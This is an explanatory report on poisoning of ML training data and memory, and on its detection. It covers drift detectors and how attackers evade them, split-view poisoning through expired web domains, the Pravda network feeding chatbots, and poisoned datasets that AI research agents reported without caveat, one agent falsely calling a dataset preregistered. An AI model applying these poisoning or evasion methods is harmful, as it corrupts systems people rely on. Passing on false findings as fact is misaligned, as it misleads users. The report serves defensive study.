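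The experiment used 120 questions about long chat histories. The simulated attacker added three false entries per question, for a total of 360, or 1.2 per cent of the memory. The entries were plain statements that reused the question's wording. A filter that checked the content of new entries rejected none of them, and accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300.

The ranking added up several terms, of which two matter here:

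score = (similarity weight × similarity to the question) + (trust weight × trust in the channel) + other terms

Trust was 0 for untrusted channels, 0.5 for unknown ones and 0.7 for the genuine conversations. Other things being equal, a false entry from an untrusted channel could therefore outrank a genuine one if its similarity score was higher by more than 0.7 × trust weight ÷ similarity weight. With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this margin was 0.175. The false entries scored 0.32 higher on similarity, so the default weights barely helped. The corrected weights of 0.35 and 0.45 raised the margin to 0.544.

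| Contents of the memory | Accuracy, trust ignored | Accuracy, default weight | Accuracy, corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entries are the only untrusted ones | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.475 |
| False entries, with many harmless untrusted ones | 0.317 | Not tested | 0.700 |
| True answers are untrusted, no false entries | 0.858 | Not tested | 0.042 |

The difference between 0.300 and 0.317 could easily be due to chance. The corrected weight produced a real improvement, but accuracy remained far below the original 0.850. False entries ranked first for 2 per cent of questions, down from 100 per cent, but still made up 8.8 per cent of what the model read.

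In the first version of the test, only false entries carried the "untrusted" label, so the label identified the poison perfectly. The second version removed this advantage by making about 94 per cent of the untrusted entries harmless. Accuracy still rose from 0.317 to 0.700. But none of the harmless untrusted entries contained an answer, so ranking them lower also removed distractions. *Utility Under Attack* therefore treats 0.700 as an upper limit on the benefit.

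In the third version, untrusted channels carry the true answers. The corrected weight kept all those entries out of the top 15, and accuracy fell to 0.042. The weight took 0.245 points from an untrusted entry's score, while similarity could add at most 0.45, so a moderately relevant trusted entry could outrank a perfectly relevant untrusted one. The model mostly declined to answer instead of inventing something, which limited the damage.

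*Utility Under Attack* instead proposes a quota on how many of the 15 places untrusted entries could take, but does not test it. The attacker in these experiments never adapted to the ranking, and one who did would probably do better.

The arithmetic does not transfer directly to training. Memory holds a fixed number of entries, so a lower score can exclude an entry entirely, whereas a training record with half the usual weight still has some influence. An attacker could offset this by sending twice as many records, unless the developer also limited each source's total. A low weight for unknown sources would do most harm where they supply information that no trusted source has, such as pictures from the only cameras in a new district.

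## How Google compares each new batch with earlier ones

Intel's filter depends partly on whether a source's data keeps the same distribution over time, but the patent application gives no formula for measuring this. Google has a working system that measures it. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain from faster or more accurate training. The paper's work is the basis of TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV), a tool in Google's free machine-learning library.

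### The schema and the daily comparison

TFDV computes summary statistics for every feature in each batch. A feature is one column of the data, such as a customer's age or payment method. Its statistics might include the average, the share of blank entries and the most common values. TFDV then checks these statistics in two ways.

One check compares the batch with a schema, a file that describes each feature, including its data type and the categories it may contain. If the schema allows only "card", "cash" and "transfer" as payment methods, a batch containing "crd" triggers an alert. TFDV can draft the schema from existing training data, but this is only a best effort, and the TensorFlow team expects developers to review and correct it.

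The other check compares the distribution of each feature in consecutive batches, such as Monday's and Tuesday's. The developer sets a threshold for each feature and receives a warning when the change exceeds it. According to TensorFlow, finding the right threshold usually takes several attempts and some knowledge of the subject. An example in Google Cloud's documentation uses a threshold of 0.1 for one column and 0.8 for another.

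An engineer then decides whether the alert reflects an error in the data or a real change in the world, such as shops accepting a new payment method. If the data is wrong, the engineer fixes whatever produced it. If the world has changed, the engineer updates the schema or the threshold, and similar batches pass from then on. An engineer who mistakes poisoned data for a real change will therefore let similar poisoned batches pass too.

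To judge sources, a developer must run the comparison separately for each one. Suppose a firm pools equal deliveries from 200 suppliers, and one supplier switches all its records to a category that used to make up 10 per cent of each supplier's data. The category's share of the pooled data rises by only 0.45 percentage points, but its share of that supplier's data rises by 90 points.

### Five measures of change

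In the table, p is a category's share in the baseline, q is its share in the new batch, and n is the number of records in the new batch. F(x) and G(x) are the shares of old and new values that are no greater than x. S is the average similarity between pairs of records.

| Measure | Formula | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference (L-infinity distance) | Largest gap between q and p in any category | Categories |
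| Population stability index (PSI) | Sum of (q − p) × ln(q ÷ p) | Categories, or numbers sorted into ranges |
| Chi-square | n × sum of (q − p)² ÷ p | Categories |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) | Largest gap between F(x) and G(x) at any x | Numbers |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), squared | S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new) | Many features at once |

TFDV uses the largest difference for categories and an approximation of the Jensen–Shannon divergence for numbers. Like the PSI, the Jensen–Shannon divergence builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p ÷ q), which measures how badly one distribution approximates another. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures of data quality in medical AI, explains that the PSI adds up this divergence in both directions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the two distributions' divergences from the midpoint between them. It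 stays finite when a category appears in only one batch, whereas the PSI becomes infinite.

*Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a fault in Google's search ranking, where a program switched from recording the age of web documents in days to recording it in hours. A 30-day-old document was then recorded as 720. Suppose the documents' ages were spread evenly between 0 and 365 days. All the old values are at most 365, but only one in 24 of the new values is, so the KS statistic is 23/24, or about 0.96, out of a maximum of 1.

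MMD compares whole records, so it suits pictures or texts that a model has converted into long lists of numbers. A kernel function scores the similarity of two records, from near 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones. If both batches come from the same distribution, records resemble those in the other batch as much as those in their own, and the three terms cancel out. A developer can shuffle the records between the two batches many times and recalculate MMD each time to see how large a value chance alone can produce.

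### One batch under several measures

Suppose a shop's baseline contains 70 per cent card payments, 20 per cent cash and 10 per cent transfers. In a new batch of 10,000 records, the shares are 60, 25 and 15 per cent.

| Payment | Baseline share | New share | Contribution to PSI | Contribution to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 143 |
| Cash | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.011 | 125 |
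| Transfer | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.020 | 250 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.047 | 518 |

The largest difference is 0.10. Tu and colleagues reproduce a sample TFDV configuration that sets the threshold for payment types at 0.01, so a developer with those settings would get an alert.

The PSI leads to the opposite conclusion, since the batch passes easily with a value of 0.047. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual thresholds from credit scoring, where lenders check whether new applicants resemble earlier ones. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one.

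This batch has a chi-square value of 518, which is highly significant. With three categories, chance alone produces a value above 9.2 only 1 per cent of the time.

The PSI and chi-square lead to different conclusions mainly because chi-square multiplies by the number of records. Without that factor, chi-square would be 0.052, close to the PSI. With only 100 records, the same shares would give a chi-square of 5.2, which is not significant even at the 5 per cent level. With a million records, a change from 70, 20 and 10 per cent to 70.2, 19.9 and 9.9 would give 21, which is highly significant, although the change is too small to noticeably affect any model.

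Significance tests flag almost everything in large batches because they test whether two distributions are exactly the same, and two real deliveries almost never are. With enough records, the test will detect a difference of any size, even one with no practical importance.

Fixed thresholds have the reverse problem, because small batches can exceed them by chance. If the baseline is much larger than the batch, random variation alone gives the PSI an average value of about (number of categories − 1) / (number of new records). For ten categories and 50 records this is 0.18, nearly double the level that supposedly indicates a change. Some statisticians therefore want to calculate the thresholds from the batch size, but this would make the PSI as oversensitive in large batches as chi-square is.

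### The number of false alarms

Suppose a firm has 500 sources with 30 features each and tests every feature daily at the 1 per cent level. That makes 15,000 tests a day, so even if nothing changes, the firm can expect about 150 false alarms a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 25 hours of an engineer's time. If the features vary independently, about a quarter of the sources would have at least one false alarm each day.

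A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Dividing it by 30 would cut falsely flagged sources to about five a day. Dividing it by all 15,000 would leave about one false alarm every 100 days, but the firm would then notice only larger real changes.

In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms over 30 days of simulated monitoring. Each day's batch was a random sample from the same set of census records with 14 features, so every alarm was false. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm. The last column is for a classifier meant to tell old records from new ones.

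| Records per day | PSI | KS | MMD | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) was useless for batches of fewer than about 200 records. A clinic that sends 50 records a day would set off the alarm every day.

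A detector that raises few false alarms can still miss real shifts. Singh also shifted one feature, age, by between five and 20 years. The KS test raised an alarm on up to 90 per cent of the days with a shift and the classifier on up to 46 per cent, but MMD with default settings detected almost nothing. MMD compares whole records, and a change in one feature out of 14 probably makes little difference to their similarity.

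Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it. An uncorrected 5 per cent test on each of 14 independent features should raise a false alarm on about half of all days, but the KS test raised one on far fewer, so the "uncorrected" version may already have included a correction.

### Thresholds learned from a source's history

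Choosing thresholds by hand for 15,000 combinations of source and feature is impractical, so several teams have tried to learn them from earlier batches. In *Towards Unsupervised Data Quality Validation on Dynamic Data*, Redyuk, Markl and Schelter (2020) proposed a method that needs neither expert rules nor labelled examples of bad data. They reasoned that experts' knowledge is often incomplete and the data keeps changing. A fuller version, published in 2021, applies standard anomaly detectors. Tu and colleagues describe it as the only earlier validation method that did not require engineers to write rules for each column.

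Tu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, developed a method that sets limits for each column as follows:

1. Calculate many statistics for every past batch, such as the number of rows, the share of blank entries and the distance from a baseline batch.
2. Work out how much each statistic normally varies, and set upper and lower limits.
3. Choose the combination of limits that should catch the most faults without exceeding a chosen rate of false alarms.
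4. Flag a new batch if it breaks any of the chosen limits.

If every past batch had exactly 50 rows, one for each US state, a batch with ten rows is almost certainly faulty. For a statistic that varies, the limits depend on how much the developer can assume about its distribution. Chebyshev's inequality, one of the rules the method uses, guarantees that at most 1/k² of values lie k or more standard deviations from the average, for any distribution with a finite spread. To keep false alarms to 0.01 per cent, Tu and colleagues' example target, k must be 100. If the statistic follows a bell curve, limits of 3.9 standard deviations are enough.

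The choice greatly affects the limits. Suppose a source sends 10,000 rows on average, with a standard deviation of 100. The bell curve gives limits of about 9,610 and 10,390, while Chebyshev's inequality gives limits of zero and 20,000, which would catch almost nothing. A method that avoids false alarms therefore needs statistics that vary little or follow a predictable pattern.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per column, the firm with 500 sources would get at most 1.5 false alarms a day, on average, instead of 150. Tu and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 of Microsoft's production pipelines, the automated processes that deliver data at regular intervals. They report that it substantially outperformed commercial tools and more than ten anomaly detection methods, even with only seven days of history. But any such limit on false alarms assumes that future batches will vary as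 past ones did, and a week of history can't show how data changes over a year, such as at Christmas.

### What the checks have caught

Most of the documented successes involve faults in the software that produces the data. Tu and colleagues list several besides the change from days to hours. A network outage at Google caused a sharp rise in blank values in one column. At Amazon, a column of language codes switched from "en-gb" to "en-GB", so a model would have treated one language as two. Fixing one data fault in Google's app store raised the app install rate by 2 per cent.

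Google's product teams have had similar experiences. One found that a text feature was in lower case in the data its live model received but in mixed case in the training data. Converting the training data to lower case measurably improved the model. Another team, while moving to a new machine-learning platform, found that a bug had left certain features out of much of its training data.

Catching these faults is valuable because the model keeps running without an error message while its predictions get worse. They are also easy cases, since nobody was trying to hide them. No published evaluation seems to test Google's system against an attacker, and the problems that Tu and colleagues aimed to detect are also accidental.

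An accidental change may be detected and still not matter. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, notes that comparing distributions doesn't require correct labels but can flag shifts that don't affect the model's performance.

### Changes that leave the measures untouched

An attacker can do harm without changing any of the summaries. Suppose a source labels 500 pictures of cars as lorries and 500 pictures of lorries as cars. The pictures and the share of each label stay the same, so every measure that looks at one feature at a time gives zero. MMD could detect the change if the developer applied it to pictures and labels together, because it compares combinations of features.

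*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same limit in fraud detection. Fraudsters change their methods while keeping their payments statistically similar to legitimate ones, so a check that examines only the payments cannot detect that the relation between a payment's features and fraud has changed. The correct labels would reveal the change, but they may arrive much later, when a customer disputes a charge.

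A detector can also miss changes because of which batches it compares. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) proves exactly which changes a detector misses when it compares two windows of data. Suppose a detector compares the last seven days with the seven days before. A source that sends the same unusual data every Sunday will pass, because each window always contains exactly one Sunday. More generally, if both windows have the same length and slide forward together, the detector misses any pattern that repeats once per window.

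A better measure does not help, because the averages over the two windows are identical. But the source must have followed the pattern from the start, or its first unusual Sunday would stand out. If the developer always compares new data with a fixed early window, the source needs a repeating pattern whose average matches that early data.

Hinder and colleagues tested the theory with MMD on artificial streams of 1,000 records, repeating each test 500 times. The results matched the predictions in all but one case. A detector with a fixed reference of 100 records missed a repeating pattern that one with a reference of 150 detected easily, so a developer can catch many of these patterns by running detectors with different windows. The team also warns that such streams might be numerically unstable and so could be hard to use against a real system.

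The same theory can reduce false alarms. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand differs between weekdays and weekends. Their method flagged weekends when it used one-day windows of data, but with one-week windows it mostly avoided flagging weekends and detected the leak.

### Attacks on drift detectors

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether attackers could fool both a malware classifier and a drift detector at once. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) altered the numerical descriptions of malicious programs until a classifier labeled them harmless. They then compared the classifier's scores for the original and altered descriptions. In one variant, they also tried to keep the altered descriptions close to the originals.

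| Size of the alterations | Success without the similarity goal | PSI | Success with the similarity goal | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.1% | 0.103 | 2.9% | 0.087 |
| Medium | 22.4% | 0.328 | 17.7% | 0.245 |
| Large | 72.0% | 0.511 | 52.7% | 0.378 |

With the detector in place, the attacker can get more malware past the classifier only by making the change in the data easier to detect. The 3 per cent that got through may be mostly programs the classifier would have missed anyway. But in the medium case with the similarity goal, nearly 18 per cent of the malware got through while the PSI stayed just below 0.25, the usual threshold for a substantial change. The comparison also favours the defender, because every program in the second group was altered. A real batch would mix altered programs with ordinary ones, so the shift would be smaller. On the other hand, the attacker had full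 access to the classifier and changed only the programs' descriptions, without having to produce programs that still worked.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) gave the attacker less information, only 10 per cent of the defender's original training data. The defender's analysts inspected the 500 most unusual files from a month's intake, so the attacker had to fool the classifier and also stay out of those 500. Larger alterations worked better against the classifier alone, raising success on one dataset from about 78 to 100 per cent. But they could reduce the attacker's success when the defender also inspected unusual files, because heavily altered files looked unlike anything the detector had learned.

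Adding more poisoned files could also weaken the attack. Yang and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding harmless, correctly labelled files that contained a trigger. Some of the detectors used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file into a short code and then tries to reconstruct it. To tell many similar poisoned files apart, the autoencoder moved them away from the normal harmless files, so new files with the trigger began to look unusual.

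This protection depended on the detector's design. When the detector relied on the malware classifier's internal representation of the files, altered malware evaded both the detector and the classifier far more easily. A developer therefore has reason to build the detector separately from the model it protects. The poisoning test was artificial in that every file the defender added during retraining came from the attacker.

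An attacker may even want to set off the alarm, because many systems respond to drift by replacing the old model with one trained on recent data. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that false data could imitate a real change and make such a system adapt to it, or could slow the system's response to a real change. They report that existing detectors cannot distinguish real drift from drift caused by an attacker, and they propose one that gives suspicious records less influence. Google sends alerts to an engineer, which avoids automatic retraining on the attacker's data, provided the engineer has time to investigate and can find out where the change came from.

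## Expired web domains in image datasets

Google's comparison requires an earlier batch from the same source. A developer who trains on a public image dataset often has none, because many of these datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses whose images would fill several hundred terabytes. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing copies of the images.

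A curator who compiles a list of image URLs and a user who downloads from it years later may see different pictures at the same address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning. The paper also describes an attack that exploits the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots.

### A new owner at the same address

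The holder of a web domain rents the name, and if the holder stops paying, anyone can register it. The new holder decides what every address on the domain serves, including addresses that an image dataset listed years ago. The captions do not change, because they are stored in the dataset's list.

When someone else takes over an expired domain, a picture served from it still passes a check on origin because it comes from the listed address. The list has no field that would show the change of owner. An encrypted connection doesn't reveal the change either. Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains and obtained valid security certificates for all of them.

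Criminals exploited expired domains long before anyone trained models on their content, for example by buying the domains of defunct banks. Whoever registers an expired domain inherits the reputation it gained from its age, its past content and the sites that link to it.

### How much of the data was for sale

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if none of four DNS lookups found an entry for it. The table shows seven of the ten datasets. Its last column gives a lower bound on the share of images that an attacker could have controlled by spending $1,000 on domains.

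| Dataset | Released | Pictures (millions) | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

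Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but COYO-700M was vulnerable from the start. Its maintainers took nearly a year to collect it, and some domains expired during that time. On the day of its release, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains for $1,000 to control 0.1 per cent of the images.

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for $60 a year.

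The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the attacker has bought the domains. To find out how many people were still downloading the datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of that dataset's pictures on the six domains. More than 800 downloads met this test and could have included poisoned pictures, but the team's server sent only a "not found" error.

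Carlini and colleagues also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack, namely domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In CC-3M they found one such domain, whose new owner returned an advertisement in place of every picture. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but they examined only a few thousand of its 5.6 million domains.

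The search also indicates how often honest sources change. Within five months of LAION-400M's release, about 175 million of its pictures no longer closely matched the originals, and nearly three-quarters of its domains served at least one changed picture, so a rule that flagged every such domain would be useless. When the team also checked for a change of owner, only three of the CC-3M domains with more than ten pictures remained suspect, even with every altered file counted as a change. Two of the three had the same owners as before, who had let their registrations lapse.

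Carlini and colleagues used this combined check only to look for past attacks, but a developer could also run it before training. The check would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying the domain.

### A simulated attack with 1,000 pictures

An attacker who buys a domain controls its pictures but not their captions. To test whether this is enough to make a model misidentify a picture, Carlini and colleagues altered a copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match pictures with text. For each of ten objects, such as an apple, they chose 1,000 captions that mentioned the object and belonged to pictures on purchasable domains, then replaced all 1,000 pictures with a single unrelated one. The attack succeeded if the trained model identified that picture as the object.

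This worked for 60 per cent of the targets. In a second test, the team put harmless pictures behind captions that the dataset marked as unsafe. About 90 per cent of these pictures triggered the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each target needed 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and the domains for all ten targets in each test would have cost no more than $1,000.

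The success rates are rough because they come from one trained model and ten targets per test. The poison was also a thousand copies of the same picture, so any developer who removes duplicates would easily find it. But 1,000 changes among 400 million pictures would hardly affect a comparison of the whole dataset with an earlier copy.

### File hashes and their cost

As a defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend that the dataset's maintainer publish a cryptographic hash of each picture with its address. The user's software then discards any picture that no longer matches its hash. This stops split-view poisoning completely if the maintainer computed the hash before the attacker took over the domain. A hash computed later matches whatever the address served that day, which may already be the attacker's picture.

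Hash checks also reject pictures that have been harmlessly altered, such as by resizing or compression. The team had a copy of CC-3M from 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A developer who enforced the hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62 per cent of the available pictures. Nearly all of these rejections were presumably false alarms, since the team's search of this dataset had found no attack.

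A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, so a resized copy gets the same or a very similar hash. COYO-700M already includes such hashes. They handle accidental changes well, but researchers have shown that an attacker can alter a different picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's. A cryptographic hash prevents this in practice because any change to the file produces a different hash, but this means it also rejects harmless changes such as resizing.

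### What maintainers do now

Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the ten datasets, and those of six, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, added cryptographic hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

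Publishing hashes achieves little if users don't check them. FaceScrub and PubFig had included hashes for years, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) describes it as still a set of links and text. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the list includes a hash of each image file. LAION also used hashes to compare its list with lists from child-protection organisations and remove links to suspected child abuse images. This matching finds only files that somebody has already identified, so it would not detect newly poisoned images.

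### New websites with no record

Checking a hash requires a trusted original, which most of the web lacks. Carlini and colleagues add that a historical baseline helps little there, because an honest web page can change completely between two visits. They suggest that developers might accept a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so an attacker would need many websites to plant one.

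The French government agency VIGINUM exposed a pro-Russian network of more than 190 sites in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model. The sites, now known as the Pravda network, published about 3.6 million articles that year. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, reports that almost all of this material is copied from Russian blogs and media. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Many observers conclude that the network publishes for web crawlers rather than people, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

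New sites like these have no history, so a developer should label them unknown. But Riddle reports that the network's pages are heavily optimised for search engines and that VIGINUM found links to them systematically inserted into Wikipedia articles. Those links would raise a score that counts links from respected sites.

### How often chatbots repeat the network's claims

Studies disagree widely about the network's effect. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network, and they repeated the falsehoods 33 per cent of the time.

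*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported the false claim, and 34 answers (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. All 34 were responses to very specific questions, none of them about widely debunked claims. The audit therefore attributes the problem more to "data voids", topics that reliable sources barely cover, than to deliberate manipulation. It also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

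A much larger study, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), also found low rates of agreement with propaganda. Greene and Shapiro generated their questions automatically from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news. They put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers (Greene and Shapiro, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, 2026). Even when the questions came from propaganda, fewer than 10 per cent of the answers agreed with it, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

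The highest figure comes from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which deliberately used topics that only Kremlin-aligned sites covered, such as the supposed capture of a Ukrainian village. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the claims in about 70 per cent of their answers, including answers that went on to question them. Claude presented the claim as true in about a fifth of all its answers and Mistral in about a third.

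Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of questions. A Pravda page is one source among many on a topic that reliable sites cover, but it may be the only source on an obscure topic. A developer who admits unknown sources to fill gaps in the data takes the same risk, because nothing else in the dataset contradicts those sources.

### Search or training

These chatbots might have found the claims through a live web search or learned them from training data. A developer can block a site from search results immediately but cannot easily remove what a model has already learned.

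The evidence for the search route is stronger. In the few answers that cited Pravda pages, the model had presumably found them through a live search. GDI observed both of its models reading Kremlin-aligned sites as they searched, and its question about the village concerned a claim only weeks old. GDI also tested a list of 191 blocked sites on Claude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claims did not clearly change, but GDI warns that the test was too small to show a difference. A blocklist also does not remove claims that have already spread to other sites, which may have happened here.

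In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, looked for evidence that Pravda pages reach models through training data. It searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 a year earlier. That is still a tiny fraction of the archive, which adds roughly two billion pages with each release.

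DFRLab also gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT. The model reproduced the article almost word for word, so the article was very likely in its training data. The team couldn't run the same test for Pravda because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Pages in the archive also may not be in the training data. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the material DFRLab tried.

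In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that governments influence what models write by controlling the media the models learn from. But no published study seems to have shown that a model learned Pravda's claims in training.

Some developers have filtered out sources without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a filter that removed every domain under EU sanctions from the training data, including the Pravda network. Its authors knew of no earlier developer that had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way. The filter catches only domains already on the sanctions list, and registering a new domain costs little.

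### A poisoned dataset on a respected website

A blocklist is even less useful when the attacker publishes on a trusted website. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested this in July 2026 with four platforms where scientists share data, including GitHub and Kaggle. Anyone can open an account on them, so the platform's reputation doesn't show whether a particular dataset is trustworthy. The account is the source that needs a label, but a new account has no record on which to base one.

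The experiment tested search rather than training. The team altered real datasets on five topics, such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and added misleading descriptions. They kept the altered copies private but made them look public to three AI agents, which then researched the topics. Across 450 runs, the agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84 per cent, reported its false findings without caveat in 49.56 per cent, and flagged a problem in only 6 per cent. One agent falsely described a poisoned dataset as preregistered, meaning that its creators had published their plan in advance.

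The team then had the agents check each dataset's provenance in five ways:

1. Look for credible papers that use the dataset.
2. Look at signs of popularity, such as downloads, stars and citations.
3. Calculate simple statistics and look for anomalies, such as impossible values.
4. Compare the dataset with others on the same topic.
5. Consider whether somebody may have manipulated the data on purpose.

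The table compares these checks with a simpler measure, an instruction to behave like a rigorous and critical scientist. Each row covers 150 new runs.

| Instructions | Used the poisoned dataset | Poison affected the findings | Flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research topic only | 86.0% | 77.33% | 8.0% |
| Act as a critical scientist | 80.7% | 55.33% | 30.67% |
| Act as a critical scientist and run the five checks | 40.0% | 8.67% | 77.33% |

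The middle column includes runs in which the agent reported false findings but added a caveat. Excluding these, the attack succeeded in 16.67 per cent of runs with the scientist instruction and in none with the five checks. The checks wrongly advised against three legitimate datasets, a false-alarm rate of 2.0 per cent. All three contained real anomalies.

Comparison with other datasets best predicted whether an agent would rate a poisoned dataset as high risk, followed by the search for anomalies. References in papers and signs of popularity were much weaker predictors. Popularity is also easy to fake, since three of the four platforms count downloads by the dataset's owner.

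The attacker in this experiment did not know about the checks or try to pass them. Gyevnár and colleagues also uploaded only one poisoned version of each dataset at a time, so the agents could compare it with honest data. Several matching poisoned versions from different accounts might defeat that comparison, much as colluding cameras defeat the check on neighbours in Intel's filter.

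## Wikipedia edits and snapshots

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label needs to go on the account rather than the site, as with the data-sharing platforms in the last experiment. A developer who labels the whole domain trusted is relying on volunteers to remove bad edits in time. Many developers rely on them. The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, says the site's text has long been a staple of language-model training. Developers get it from official copies of the site or, perhaps more often, as part of larger datasets.

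### Detecting vandalism without reading the edit

An edit's time, place and history help predict whether it is vandalism. West, Kannan and Lee (2010), in *Detecting Wikipedia Vandalism via Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Revision Metadata*, built a detector that used only an edit's metadata, not its text: the time, the article, the editor's username or network address, and the editor's comment.

The team identified vandalism using "rollback", a one-click tool that about 4,700 trusted users used to undo blatantly bad edits. Of the 298 million edits to English Wikipedia up to November 2009, these users had rolled back 5.7 million, which the team counted as vandalism. The team left the remaining edits unlabeled because some were vandalism that nobody had rolled back. The table compares the two groups for encyclopedia articles in the final year.

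| Feature | Rolled-back edits | Other edits |
|---|---|---|
| Time since a registered editor's first edit (median) | 0.07 days | 765 days |
| Time since an unregistered editor's first edit (median) | 0.01 days | 1.97 days |
| Time since anyone last edited the article (median) | 1.03 hours | 9.67 hours |
| Length of the editor's comment (average) | 18 characters | 42 characters |
| Share from unregistered editors | 85% | 29% |

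Wikipedia published the network addresses of unregistered editors, so the team could infer their country and local time. Trusted users had rolled back 2.85 per cent of the edits from Italy and 12.08 per cent of those from Australia. An edit made on a Tuesday was twice as likely to be vandalism as one made on a Saturday. But country alone would make a poor filter, because rejecting every Australian edit would have removed about 81,000 rolled-back edits and 589,000 others.

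West and colleagues also scored the past record of each editor, article, topic category and country:

score = sum of 2^(−days since each rolled-back edit ÷ 10) ÷ size of the group

A higher score is worse. An article vandalized today, 10 days ago and 20 days ago scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and its score halves after ten days without vandalism. A country's score is divided by its size, which is the number of earlier edits from there. A single editor's size is always 1, because dividing by the editor's own edits would let vandals improve their scores with many trivial good edits. However, an honest editor who makes 500 edits a day and a few mistakes can score as badly as a vandal. A new account also starts with a perfect score, so an editor's score is useful mainly alongside other features, such as account age.

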